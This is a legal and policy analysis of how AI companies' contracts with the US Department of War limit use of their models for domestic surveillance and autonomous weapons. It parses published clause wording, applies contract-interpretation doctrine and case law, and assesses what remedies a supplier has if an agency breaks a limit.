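The directive does not ban them either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive systems from that review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it in an urgent case. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the government calls it "a flexible term", so the institution that wants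 to use a weapon decides how much human judgment it needs. Emil Michael's claim that existing rules already barred such weapons was therefore wrong, or at least imprecise.

The Department can also rewrite the directive, and Congress has required it only to notify the defence committees of changes. The surveillance programmes eventually ran into a statute or a constitutional rule that the agencies could interpret but not repeal, whereas a reviewer of an autonomous weapon would find little to apply beyond the Department's own policy and the general laws of war. A contractual ban on such weapons is therefore a poor example of a clause that duplicates existing law.

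### How the errors came to light

People who think the law works well enough without help from suppliers can cite the same history. Government lawyers rejected Yoo's opinion before any outsider had read it. An appeals court and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records. The Supreme Court has ruled against the government on phone location twice in eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* describes how Congress has set an expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702, and so has revisited it regularly. Defenders of the Department's position prefer these democratic and judicial checks to a company's judgment, and the checks did correct serious errors.

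But these checks were slow and depended on luck. The public learned of Stellar Wind after four years and of the telephone records after seven, both times through a leak. Without Snowden, the New York judges would have had no case to decide. The agencies began buying location data at least eight years ago, and no court has yet told them to stop. The inspectors general did not publish their review of Stellar Wind until 2009, after the programme had ended. Some of these checks have since weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. He also removed three members of the privacy board that had found against the telephone records programme, leaving the board without a quorum.

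A second reader of the law could have made a difference in the years before the correction, but the history does not show that a supplier with a contractual limit would have acted as one. The telephone companies had lawyers and knew directly what they were handing over, and most of them cooperated.

### Where AI surveillance falls

The legal status of mass surveillance with AI depends mostly on where the data came from. Surveillance law has concentrated on how the government acquires information, and it has few rules on what an agency may do with data it already holds. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

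| What the agency does with an AI system | Status | Who has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts domestic calls recorded in bulk without warrants | Plainly unlawful | The Supreme Court and Congress |
| Analyses phone location records that police demanded from a company without a warrant | Plainly unlawful, barring an emergency | The Supreme Court, since June 2026 |
| Builds profiles from phone location records bought from a broker | Disputed | Only executive branch lawyers |
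| Searches Section 702 data for Americans' messages | Disputed | Congress and the FISA court allowed it; a trial judge found a violation |
| Builds profiles from purchased shopping records or public posts | Lawful on the prevailing view | The Supreme Court's cases of the 1970s, which *Chatrie* may have weakened |

Parnell's statement is correct for the first two rows. Dario Amodei's example of purchased data falls in the third or last row, depending on the records. Even the first two rows describe only the published law, because a classified programme may rest on further legal opinions that nobody outside the government has seen, as Stellar Wind and the telephone programme did.

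The view that contractual limits are redundant therefore holds for a core of conduct that no official openly defends. But for most of what Anthropic said it feared, the law was unsettled or permissive, and only the body that wanted to use the system had decided whether the conduct was lawful.

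## What the published clauses say

When only the agency has decided that a kind of surveillance is lawful, a supplier's use limit matters only if its wording goes beyond that decision. Little of this wording is public. OpenAI released several paragraphs of its agreement with the Department of War. Other suppliers' terms are known only from court records, phrases quoted in the press and contract documents with long passages redacted.

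### How courts read a contract

American courts start with the words of a contract and turn to general rules when those words are unclear. They prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. If a specific term conflicts with a general one, the specific term governs. Courts treat an outside document as part of the contract only if the contract clearly identifies and adopts it.

Suppose a lease lets the tenant use a flat for any lawful purpose but later forbids dogs. Keeping a dog is lawful, so the two terms conflict, and the ban governs because it is more specific. If the lease forbade only dogs that city law already bans, the terms would not conflict and the tenant would lose nothing. A judge might then prefer a reading that gives the ban some further meaning, but clear wording overrides that preference, and lawyers often repeat a point for safety.

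The rule on outside documents applies to government contracts. In *Smithson v. United States* (1988), a farmer argued that the Farmers Home Administration had broken its loan agreement with him by ignoring its own regulations. The agreement mentioned the regulations, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract claims, held that a general mention did not make each of them a promise to the borrower. A supplier that wants to hold an agency to surveillance law under the contract therefore needs more than a general reference to "applicable law".

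### OpenAI's text of 28 February

The extract that OpenAI published on 28 February begins by allowing the Department to "use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The same sentence refers to operational requirements, which the Department sets for itself, and to safety and oversight protocols that the extract does not identify. Even with these additions, the permission is about as broad as a clause that simply allows any lawful use.

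Under a second paragraph, which covers intelligence work, any handling of private information "will comply with" five authorities: the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 (the statute behind the modern intelligence system), FISA, Executive Order 12333, and directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". This wording is explicit enough to avoid the farmer's problem in *Smithson*, so OpenAI could probably treat a FISA violation in this work as a breach of contract. But the paragraph forbids nothing that the five authorities allow, and the executive branch can change the last two without Congress.

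The next sentence bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It is the only sentence on intelligence work that might forbid something lawful, but its qualifying words narrow it severely. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, any constraint at all would arguably take the monitoring outside the ban. The NSA held records of nearly every call in the country under its telephone records programme, yet it could have called the programme constrained because analysts could start a search only from a suspicious number.

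It is also unclear what "private information" covers. The DIA claims it needs no warrant for the location data it buys, so Transformer asked whether the agency would regard such data as private.

The closing phrase, "as consistent with these authorities", is awkwardly worded and could be read in two ways. OpenAI could argue that the previous sentence already requires compliance with the five authorities, so this one must forbid something more to have any effect. The Department could reply that the phrase limits the ban to what the authorities already forbid. The Department's reading fits the words better, and the preference for giving each term some effect does not override clear wording.

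OpenAI staff described the text in ways that are hard to reconcile. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said that the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but said that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition. Transformer pressed her for the clause, but she did not respond, and Barak could not point to one either. The published extract does not mention purchased data.

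The weapons clause likewise applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and there it bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own. Because Directive 3000.09 leaves the Department to decide how much human judgment is appropriate, the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI's summary of its red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", has no such condition.

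### The addition of 2 March

Two days later OpenAI announced two more sentences. The first protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of them. The sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA.

Tillipman saw that this introduction could either reinforce the ban or put a condition on it. If it reinforces the ban, the Department has promised not to conduct domestic surveillance and gives the laws as the reason. If it is a condition, the Department has promised only to avoid domestic surveillance that those laws prohibit, and the sentence duplicates the February text. She leaned towards the second reading because the rest of the published language ties its limits to existing authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

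The breadth of the ban supports her. The ban omits the word "mass", so taken literally it would prohibit even transcribing a court-approved wiretap on one suspected spy. The Department probably did not mean to give that up. A judge who thought so would look for words that narrow the ban to a sensible scope, and "consistent with applicable laws" is the obvious choice.

The second sentence suggests the opposite. It begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to introduce a clarification, and states that the Department understands the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, for example through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

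In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, showed how a hostile government lawyer might get around this sentence. The lawyer would give "surveillance" its technical meaning in FISA, roughly the interception of communications, so analysing location records bought from a broker would not count. The lawyer would read "tracking" and "monitoring" as watching someone over time, so a single query, such as who in Tulsa had a certain make of phone near a certain street on 2 March, would be neither. The lawyer would also rely on the words "the Department understands", which are weaker than "this limitation prohibits".

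The rule that every term should have some effect defeats the first of these arguments. Buying a file from a broker cannot intercept a communication, so if "surveillance" had only its FISA meaning, and the other two words were read as narrowly, the example about purchased data would describe something that could never happen. The parties must therefore have used the words more broadly. The example also undermines reading "consistent with applicable laws" as a condition. The Department's position is that buying such data is lawful, so if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, the Department could say that it never covered the purchases the parties singled out.

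The same example helps answer a question that Laperruque (2026) thought the text left open. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asked whether the clause would stop the Department from sorting purchased data to follow travel near the border, or from building profiles of people who had visited certain websites. The government has long maintained that only collecting data counts as surveillance, not what officials later do with it. The sentence refers to "procurement or use", which suggests that later analysis can also break the promise.

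Carson's point about "the Department understands" is weaker than it looks, because American courts generally enforce the meaning that both parties gave a term, and a written record of one party's understanding is good evidence against that party if it later changes its position. Carson himself thought the language, if carried out in good faith, improved on current law, because nothing now stops intelligence agencies from analysing commercial databases about Americans.

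The 2 March addition therefore probably does more than repeat the law. Although it opens by invoking three existing laws, its mention of purchased data gives OpenAI a good argument that the Department promised to give up something it regards as lawful. The argument depends on a judge, or someone else with authority, applying the rules of interpretation, and on the unpublished parts of the agreement. An unpublished clause that defined "surveillance" by reference to FISA, or that gave the permission for all lawful purposes priority over everything else, could reverse the result.

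Even on this favourable reading, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap. Tillipman warned that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the parties may disagree about whether the limit covers information about particular Americans that a broader task produces incidentally. The Department's compliance would then depend on how it described the task, not on what the system produced.

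Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred were American, the command would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately surveilling them. Intelligence officials already call such collection incidental. The clause would have closed this gap if it had covered surveillance that the Department expects as well as surveillance it intends.

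Other gaps are smaller. Carson's single query about phones in Tulsa might still fall outside the clause, although a judge could well call it a deliberate use of identifiable data to monitor people. American intelligence law uses "U.S. person" mainly for citizens and permanent residents, so the clause may not protect a student on a visa. The published text also does not define "identifiable", which matters because an AI system can often identify the person behind an unnamed record.

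### The law as it stood at signing

A contract clause that prohibits conduct by referring to other rules can weaken when those rules change. OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must still meet current standards even if the government later loosens the rules. Such a clause would add nothing on the day of signing, but it would add a restriction as soon as the president rewrote Executive Order 12333 to allow more surveillance.

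The anonymous guest authors at Astral Codex Ten considered OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard, and the national security lawyer they consulted was very sceptical of it. The opening permission refers to "all lawful purposes" and "applicable law" with no date, and as the guest authors understood it, later clauses do not automatically override that permission. Mowshowitz was confident that the intelligence paragraph does not fix the current wording of the laws, but he could see a case that the weapons paragraph does, since it cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023.

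That date works against OpenAI. Since the parties fixed one document at a particular version, a judge may infer that they left the others free to change. "Applicable DoD directives" almost certainly means the directives in force at the time. The years in the statutes' titles do not help OpenAI, because "1978" is part of FISA's name and nobody supposes that the parties meant the 1978 text.

OpenAI does have an argument by analogy. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that when a statute refers to another statute by title, it adopts that statute as it stood at the time, but when it refers to a general subject, it adopts the law on that subject as it changes. The rule concerns statutes, not contracts, but if a judge applied it here, the references to named statutes and the numbered executive order would stay fixed, and only "applicable law" and "applicable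 directives" would change as the law does.

On that view, the objection about the opening permission is somewhat weaker. Suppose a new executive order makes a practice lawful that the old one forbade. The general permission would allow the practice, but the fixed reference would forbid it and would govern because it is more specific. Each use would then have to be lawful when it occurs and also meet the standards of early 2026. OpenAI probably meant this, and one plain sentence could have achieved it, but the published text contains no such sentence. The company's explanation on its website is not part of the contract unless the contract adopts it.

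A freeze would also preserve the weaknesses of the old law. The Department has to obey the June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie* on phone location records regardless of its contracts, but a contractual standard fixed in February might not include that ruling. If OpenAI alleged a breach, the Department could argue that the standard excluded the ruling, and OpenAI would answer that the Court had only explained what the Fourth Amendment already meant.

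### What is known of Anthropic's limits

Anthropic has not published its agreement with the Department or the version of its usage policy that covered the Department's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted a declaration saying that this version "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the limits were in a government-specific addendum to its policy and applied broadly.

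From these descriptions, the limits look like freestanding prohibitions, because they name the conduct and do not mention the Fourth Amendment or FISA. A judge who read such a ban next to a licence for all lawful purposes would apply the ban even where the surveillance was lawful, as with the lease that forbids dogs. The weakness, as Wittes noted, is that "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. If the addendum defines the term, the definition is not public.

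The rule on outside documents matters more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's limits were in a policy rather than in the body of a contract. The policy bound the contractors whose platforms carried Claude, but it bound the Department only if the Department's contracts with those firms clearly adopted it. Emil Michael complained about the 25 pages of terms as though they were binding, and wrote that Anthropic had questioned a use that its terms of service permitted. Both remarks would help show that the Department thought the policy applied to it.

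Press reports describe some of the terms Anthropic wanted in a new agreement. According to a New York Times account quoted by Transformer, the company was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Department would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans.

The Department's drafts contained qualifiers that worried Anthropic's lawyers. Under one clause on human oversight, the Department would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only "as appropriate". Mowshowitz read this to mean that the Department could decide an override was not appropriate, in which case the clause would require nothing. By his account, the Department was willing near the end of the negotiations to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyse bulk data about Americans.

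If these accounts are right, the talks with Anthropic collapsed over purchased data on 27 February, yet on 2 March the Department accepted language from OpenAI that, on the more natural reading, restricts the use of such data. The Department may have conceded to OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, perhaps because the new wording did not look like a veto. Or it may read "intentionally" and "surveillance" much as Carson's hostile lawyer does, and believe that it conceded nothing. No public document settles which explanation is correct, and the promise OpenAI signed may be quite different from the one Anthropic sought under the same name.

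### What Google, xAI and the other suppliers accepted

xAI, which accepted an all-lawful-use clause before the break with Anthropic, agreed first. A defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios, but none of the wording is public.

More is known about Google's agreement of late April. Google confirmed that the Department may use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The Next Web also quotes a sentence on limits, which covers mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons. The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," either of them, and the sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

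Each part of that sentence is weaker than OpenAI's March text. "Not intended for" describes the product and does not bind the buyer. Lawyers write "shall not" for a duty and often use "should not" for a recommendation. The last phrase may qualify surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Department could carry out mass surveillance of Americans as long as it judged the oversight appropriate. Google could argue that "should not be used" must forbid something, under the rule that each term should have some effect. But the agreement, as quoted by TechRadar, also denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making".

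Google also reportedly gave up control of the running system. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information on this point, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

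On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The press release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The terms have stayed largely undisclosed. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

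Some contract papers came out in September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and their later amendments. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so the absence proves little. The OpenAI amendment predates the company's surveillance addition by three days, so it cannot be used to confirm that addition's wording. An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines.

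Even the released papers are not entirely reliable. One of them, an OpenAI document, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a government lawyer first confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft.

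| Supplier | Terms on surveillance | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy in force before the break) | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Descriptions in court records |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that mentions purchased data | Extracts that OpenAI published; a partly blacked-out amendment |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose; "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Phrases quoted in press reports |
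| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | All lawful use | A defence official's confirmation and the May press release |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | The May press release |

In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals made after the break with Anthropic appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. The available evidence in the table supports that view. Only OpenAI's terms contain a published limit that seems to cover lawful surveillance.

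### Three past programmes under three clauses

The differences in wording are easier to see when applied to surveillance that actually happened. Imagine that the agencies behind three past programmes had run them on a supplier's AI system, under one of these terms:

- **Any lawful use.** The agency may use the system for all lawful purposes.
- **Prohibition by reference.** The agency's handling of private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment and FISA.
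- **Freestanding prohibition.** The agency will not use the system to obtain, store or analyse records about Americans in bulk, from any source, whether or not the law allows it.

The table shows what each term would have forbidden while the programme was running, assuming everyone accepted the government's view of the law at the time.

| Programme | Any lawful use | Prohibition by reference | Freestanding prohibition |
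|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless programme, from 2001 | Allowed | Allowed: government lawyers read FISA as optional | Bulk call and internet records forbidden; interceptions allowed |
| Bulk telephone records, from 2006 | Allowed | Allowed: the FISA court had approved the collection | Forbidden |
| Purchased location data | Allowed | Allowed: the DIA's lawyers saw no need for a warrant | Forbidden |

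The first two columns match in every row. As long as the government's lawyers decide what the law means, a promise to obey named laws forbids no more than a licence for lawful purposes. Both the prohibition by reference and the any-lawful-use clause would have begun to forbid the telephone programme in 2015, when an appeals court rejected the government's reading of the law.

A supplier that disagreed with the government would have had its strongest case in 2001, because FISA described its own procedures as exclusive and a contract that named FISA would have let the supplier quote that word as part of the contract. The supplier's case would have been much weaker in 2006, when the agency held a court order. For purchased data, a promise to follow the Fourth Amendment would have left the supplier arguing a question the Supreme Court had not decided.

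The freestanding prohibition on mass surveillance does better, but it does not cover the interceptions of 2001. The NSA selected those calls and emails because it suspected a link to terrorists, and did not collect them in bulk. They were also the part of the programme most clearly at odds with FISA. A supplier that also wants to rule out illegal surveillance of selected people needs a second term, for instance that the agency will not use the system on communications intercepted inside the United States without an individual court order.

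The clause uses the verbs "obtain, store or analyse". If it forbade only "collecting" records in bulk, the agencies could rely on their old, narrow definition of that word.

OpenAI's March addition would have fallen somewhere between the last two columns. On the more natural reading, it forbids the deliberate use of purchased data to monitor Americans, and each of the DIA's five approved searches of American location records looks like such a use. Buying a worldwide file that happened to include Americans might have passed as unintentional. The telephone programme might have too, since the government would have said it was looking for terrorists' contacts, not watching the public.

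OpenAI reports that, as part of their arrangement, the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the company's services without a new agreement. The NSA ran the first two programmes and the DIA bought the location data, so this exclusion would have kept the system out of all three without anyone having to decide what the law meant. It would have been more effective than any definition of surveillance, because it is usually easier to establish who the user is than whether a use is surveillance.

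OpenAI describes its exclusion of the Department's intelligence agencies but does not quote the clause. Laperruque called the exclusion meaningful but asked how it would apply to joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether an intelligence agency could ask another part of the Department to run a task for it. The exclusion would not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, because it is not an intelligence agency.

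## What the supplier can do about a breach

Public bodies enforce surveillance law, but when an agency breaks a use limit in its contract, the supplier has to seek a remedy itself, under rules that favour the government at almost every step. To use those rules, the supplier must show that the agency broke a promise in the contract, not just a law.

### When a legal duty becomes a contractual one

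In *Smithson v. U.S.* (1988), a farm loan agreement was "subject to" the lending agency's regulations. The Federal Circuit read this to mean that the regulations prevailed over conflicting terms in the agreement, but not that the agency had promised to follow every regulation.

In *St. Christopher Associates, L.P. v. United States* (2008), the owner of an apartment building for the elderly had asked the federal housing department in 1997 to approve higher rents, and the department never replied. The Federal Circuit agreed that a regulation obliged the department to consider such requests, but it found no breach of contract because the agreement did not mention the regulation and the court refused to treat it as part of the contract. So an agency can neglect a legal duty towards its contract partner without breaking the contract.

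The government accepts that different wording would give a different result. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed when the Smithsons asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, it acknowledged that a contract can make regulations binding on an agency as contractual terms. Three wordings show the range:

- "This agreement is subject to applicable law." This ranks the law above the contract and promises nothing.
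- "The customer will comply with applicable law." This is a promise in form, but it takes in the whole body of federal law, and the judges in *Smithson* doubted that an agency would ever mean to expose itself so widely. A supplier that relied on it could easily lose.
- "The customer will not search Americans' private messages without a court order, and a search that violates FISA is a breach of this agreement." This creates a contractual duty, even though it repeats a legal one.

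Anthropic's terms for federal buyers contain a clause of the second kind. Anthropic's usage policy names forbidden uses, so it is a better basis for a claim if the agency's contract adopted it.

Courts have been more willing to add terms that help the government. In the Court of Claims' *G. L. Christian and Associates v. the United States* (1963), the government had cancelled a military housing contract that gave it no right to cancel. The court read the right into the agreement because procurement regulations required a cancellation clause in contracts of that kind. The difference arises because no regulation requires agencies to write FISA into their software licences. A supplier that wants the agency's legal duties in the contract therefore has to put them there.

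### The claim under an ordinary contract

The supplier's options then depend on the type of agreement. Most federal purchases use procurement contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, and the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disputes over them. A supplier that believes an agency has broken a use limit would proceed as follows:

1. It sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the agency employee who manages the contract. It can ask for money or for an interpretation of a term.
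2. The officer decides, usually within 60 days. For a claim above $100,000, the supplier must certify that it makes the claim in good faith, and the officer may set a later date. Silence counts as a refusal.
3. The supplier appeals to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sues within a year in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.
4. The board or judge considers the dispute afresh, and the loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit.

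The right to ask for an interpretation matters most for the second-reader view. If the customer promises in the contract to comply with FISA, the supplier can ask a judge whether a particular use complies, even if the supplier is not a target of the surveillance. The statute alone gives it no such right. But a judge may decline to answer a question that looks abstract, and secrecy can end the case. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract claim and the defence to it, the court should leave the parties where they stand.

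The supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute. The standard disputes clause requires it to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved, and the same duty applies to contracts for commercial products, according to Mondaq's *Contract Spotlight*. A supplier that refuses to follow the contracting officer's directions during that time has generally abandoned or repudiated the contract, according to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*. It could then owe the government damages.

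The standard clause's duty to continue performing covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, which Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains as disputes that some other clause could resolve, such as the clauses on changes or termination. A use limit often has no such clause, so the supplier could argue that its complaint merely relates to the contract and that the duty does not apply. However, agencies can choose an alternative version that also covers disputes "relating to" the contract. The General Services Administration's standard terms for commercial software are even stricter, because a supplier that believes the agency is in breach must keep performing while it pursues its claim.

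A supplier may stop work if the government's breach is serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract, as a long failure to pay can be. One forbidden search among millions of permitted ones might not qualify. The supplier has to decide whether to stop before a judge rules on the question, and if it stops without sufficient grounds, it is itself in breach.

### Other transactions

The Department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", a type of agreement Congress created to let agencies work with companies unwilling to accept the usual procurement rules. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a March 2025 memorandum made such agreements a default choice for much of the Department's software buying. Tillipman noted that OpenAI did not identify the type of its February 2026 agreement.

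The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transactions. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) says there is therefore "no statutory process" for disagreements, and that the parties may want to write their own. They can negotiate who hears a complaint, how quickly the other side must reply, and whether a mediator or arbitrator takes part. A supplier with enough bargaining power could obtain more than an ordinary contract would give it, such as an arbitrator with a security clearance or a right to suspend service during a dispute. A supplier that did not negotiate a process might have a promise but no agreed way to enforce it.

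The same guide shows what the Department may ask for in return. Under the guide, officials should consider a right to change the agreement without the supplier's consent, for instance to meet critical requirements. Used broadly, that right could remove a use limit, and the supplier's protest might concern only compensation for the change. Officials should also consider what the government is owed if the supplier leaves, such as repayment of the government's investment and licences to technology developed under the agreement. If a supplier withdrew over a breach, its exit clause could require it to let the government keep using some of its work.

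If the agreement provides no procedure, the supplier can try the Court of Federal Claims, which has general power to hear contract claims against the government. In 2017 that court let a damages claim under an other transaction proceed for the first time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* (2017). Spectre, a company working with NASA patents on pressure sensors, sought more than $47 million, of which about $45 million was expected profit and $215,000 was money it had paid to NASA. Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs Procurement Contracts* (2025) reports that the court rejected the claim in August 2025, and the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025) records that the parties agreed to end the appeal that December.

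Spectre gives a supplier little support. Neither side disputed that NASA's agreement was a contract, so the judge did not have to decide when an other transaction counts as one. The court also requires a claim for money. Judges usually presume that a broken contract entitles the injured party to damages, but they have made exceptions for agreements that concern only the parties' conduct. The government could argue that a promise not to use software in a certain way is such an agreement. McDowell, a government contracts lawyer, called the situation a "jurisdictional black hole" in the title of *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, and proposed requiring a clause that expressly provides for money.

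A supplier that sells to the agency through another company has no contract with the government on which to sue. Anthropic would have had to bring a claim against Palantir over uses of Claude on Palantir's platform, or persuade Palantir to bring one on its behalf. A contractor that depends on the Department for much of its business has little reason to make a claim against the government.

### Compensation, not an order to stop

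Even a supplier that proves a breach will rarely get an order to stop it. In 2025 a security company asked the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals to reinstate a contract that the General Services Administration had ended. The board said it had no power to order "that type of specific performance", according to Mondaq's *And the OSCDAR Goes to the CDAcademy Awards*. The Court of Federal Claims faces the same limit on contract claims of this type. Ordinary federal courts can issue injunctions against agencies, but not to enforce a contract. The Supreme Court relied on that rule in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), when it allowed the government to stop paying grants while the recipients sued.

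If someone with standing sues and a judge finds that a surveillance programme violates the Fourth Amendment, the judge can order the agency to end it. The contract lets the supplier sue as well, but for a weaker remedy.

The government may also end an ordinary contract whenever it decides that doing so serves its interest. It then pays for the work done, plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. An agency that tires of a supplier's objections can therefore end the contract at little cost, without showing that the objections were wrong.

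Bad faith is the main limit on this power. After the US Agency for International Development (USAID) dismissed its contract staff in 2025, they sued, arguing that officials had used the termination clause as a pretext. In *Danziger et al v US* (2026), a U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge let the case continue, partly because of officials' public statements. *USAID Contractors Can Proceed With DOGE Terminations Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) mentions Elon Musk's description of the agency as a "viper's nest". Crowell & Moring, the law firm representing the workers, stressed in *COFC Holds that USAID Contractors Properly Pleaded Breach of Contract* (2026) that an improper termination entitles them to damages on top of the usual termination payments. In May the court certified a class of more than 1,000 people, according to *Class Of More Than 1,000 USAID Contract Workers Certified* (Mealey's,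 2026).

That ruling accepted the allegations as true for the time being, so the workers still have to prove them. But it gives some support to a supplier whose customer cancels because the supplier complained of a breach, especially if officials announce their reasons on social media. In April 2026 the same court allowed a building contractor to pursue a similar claim against the Army Corps of Engineers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sand Point Can Claim Animus Caused Army Corps Order Termination* (2026).

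OpenAI wrote that it could end its agreement if the Department broke the terms, "as with any contract". That would be doubtful under an ordinary government contract, because the supplier has a duty to keep performing. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it depends on the exit clause the parties negotiated. Washington Technology reported Tillipman's point that OpenAI has not disclosed whether it must give notice or allow the Department time to correct a breach. Tillipman also cited a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

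### If the law changes after signing

OpenAI described its contract as holding the Department to surveillance law as it stood in early 2026. In bank cases in the 1990s, courts settled whether the government can escape such a promise by changing the law.

In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings banks failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay out. Regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones by agreeing that the buyer could count part of the price it paid, recorded as "supervisory goodwill", towards the capital that the law required it to hold. Congress forbade this in 1989, which left some banks with too little capital, and the government seized them.

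In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine justices held that the government had to pay damages. The government had argued that a contract cannot limit Congress's power to change the rules, and that courts should find a promise to limit it only in unmistakable terms. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, reasoned that the regulators had agreed to bear the cost if the rules changed, and that paying it left Congress free to change them. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others thought the promise was unmistakable.

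A supplier that relies on a frozen legal standard would be in a somewhat better position than the banks. The 1989 statute made it illegal for regulators to keep their promise. A statute or executive order that merely permitted more surveillance would leave the Department free to keep its promise not to conduct it, so the Department could hardly argue that the change had made performance impossible. Souter's reasoning does not extend to a supplier that asks a court to stop the surveillance, because it depends on the banks having asked for money. An order forbidding the surveillance would restrain the government's use of a sovereign power, and a court would require unmistakable contract language before finding that an agency had agreed to that.

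The contract's wording decides who bears the risk that the law will change. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2004) describes a Federal Circuit ruling that year against another savings bank. The bank's agreement extended its references to "any successor regulation", so the new rules became part of the contract and the government owed nothing. Where a contract has no such clause, the Supreme Court's decision in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) helps the supplier. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for drilling rights off North Carolina before Congress passed a law that delayed their project, and the Court ordered the government to return the money. According to the summary in Midpage's *Public Housing Authorities Directors Association*, the case means that a contract incorporates the existing statutes it mentions but presumably not later ones.

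That presumption comes from contract law, so it supports OpenAI's reading better than the rule about statutes that refer to other statutes does. The permission for "all lawful purposes" is still a difficulty because it is undated. Drafters can avoid the doubt by specifying a date, as in a clause quoted in *Codex Corp* (1981) that adopted the military's procurement rules "as in effect on the date of this contract".

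### One forbidden search, in dollars

Suppose a supplier has a two-year agreement with an agency, worth up to $200 million, and the agency has promised not to search Americans' private messages without a court order. An analyst at the agency obtains 50,000 of one American's stored emails from her email provider without a warrant and has the supplier's AI system read them all. Both the law and the contract forbid this.

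Contract damages put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. At 400 tokens an email (a token is a word or part of one), searching 50,000 emails takes 20 million tokens. If the supplier charges $5 per million tokens, the agency owes $100 for the search. If running the search cost the supplier $60, the supplier made $40 that it would not have made without the breach, so by this measure it has lost nothing.

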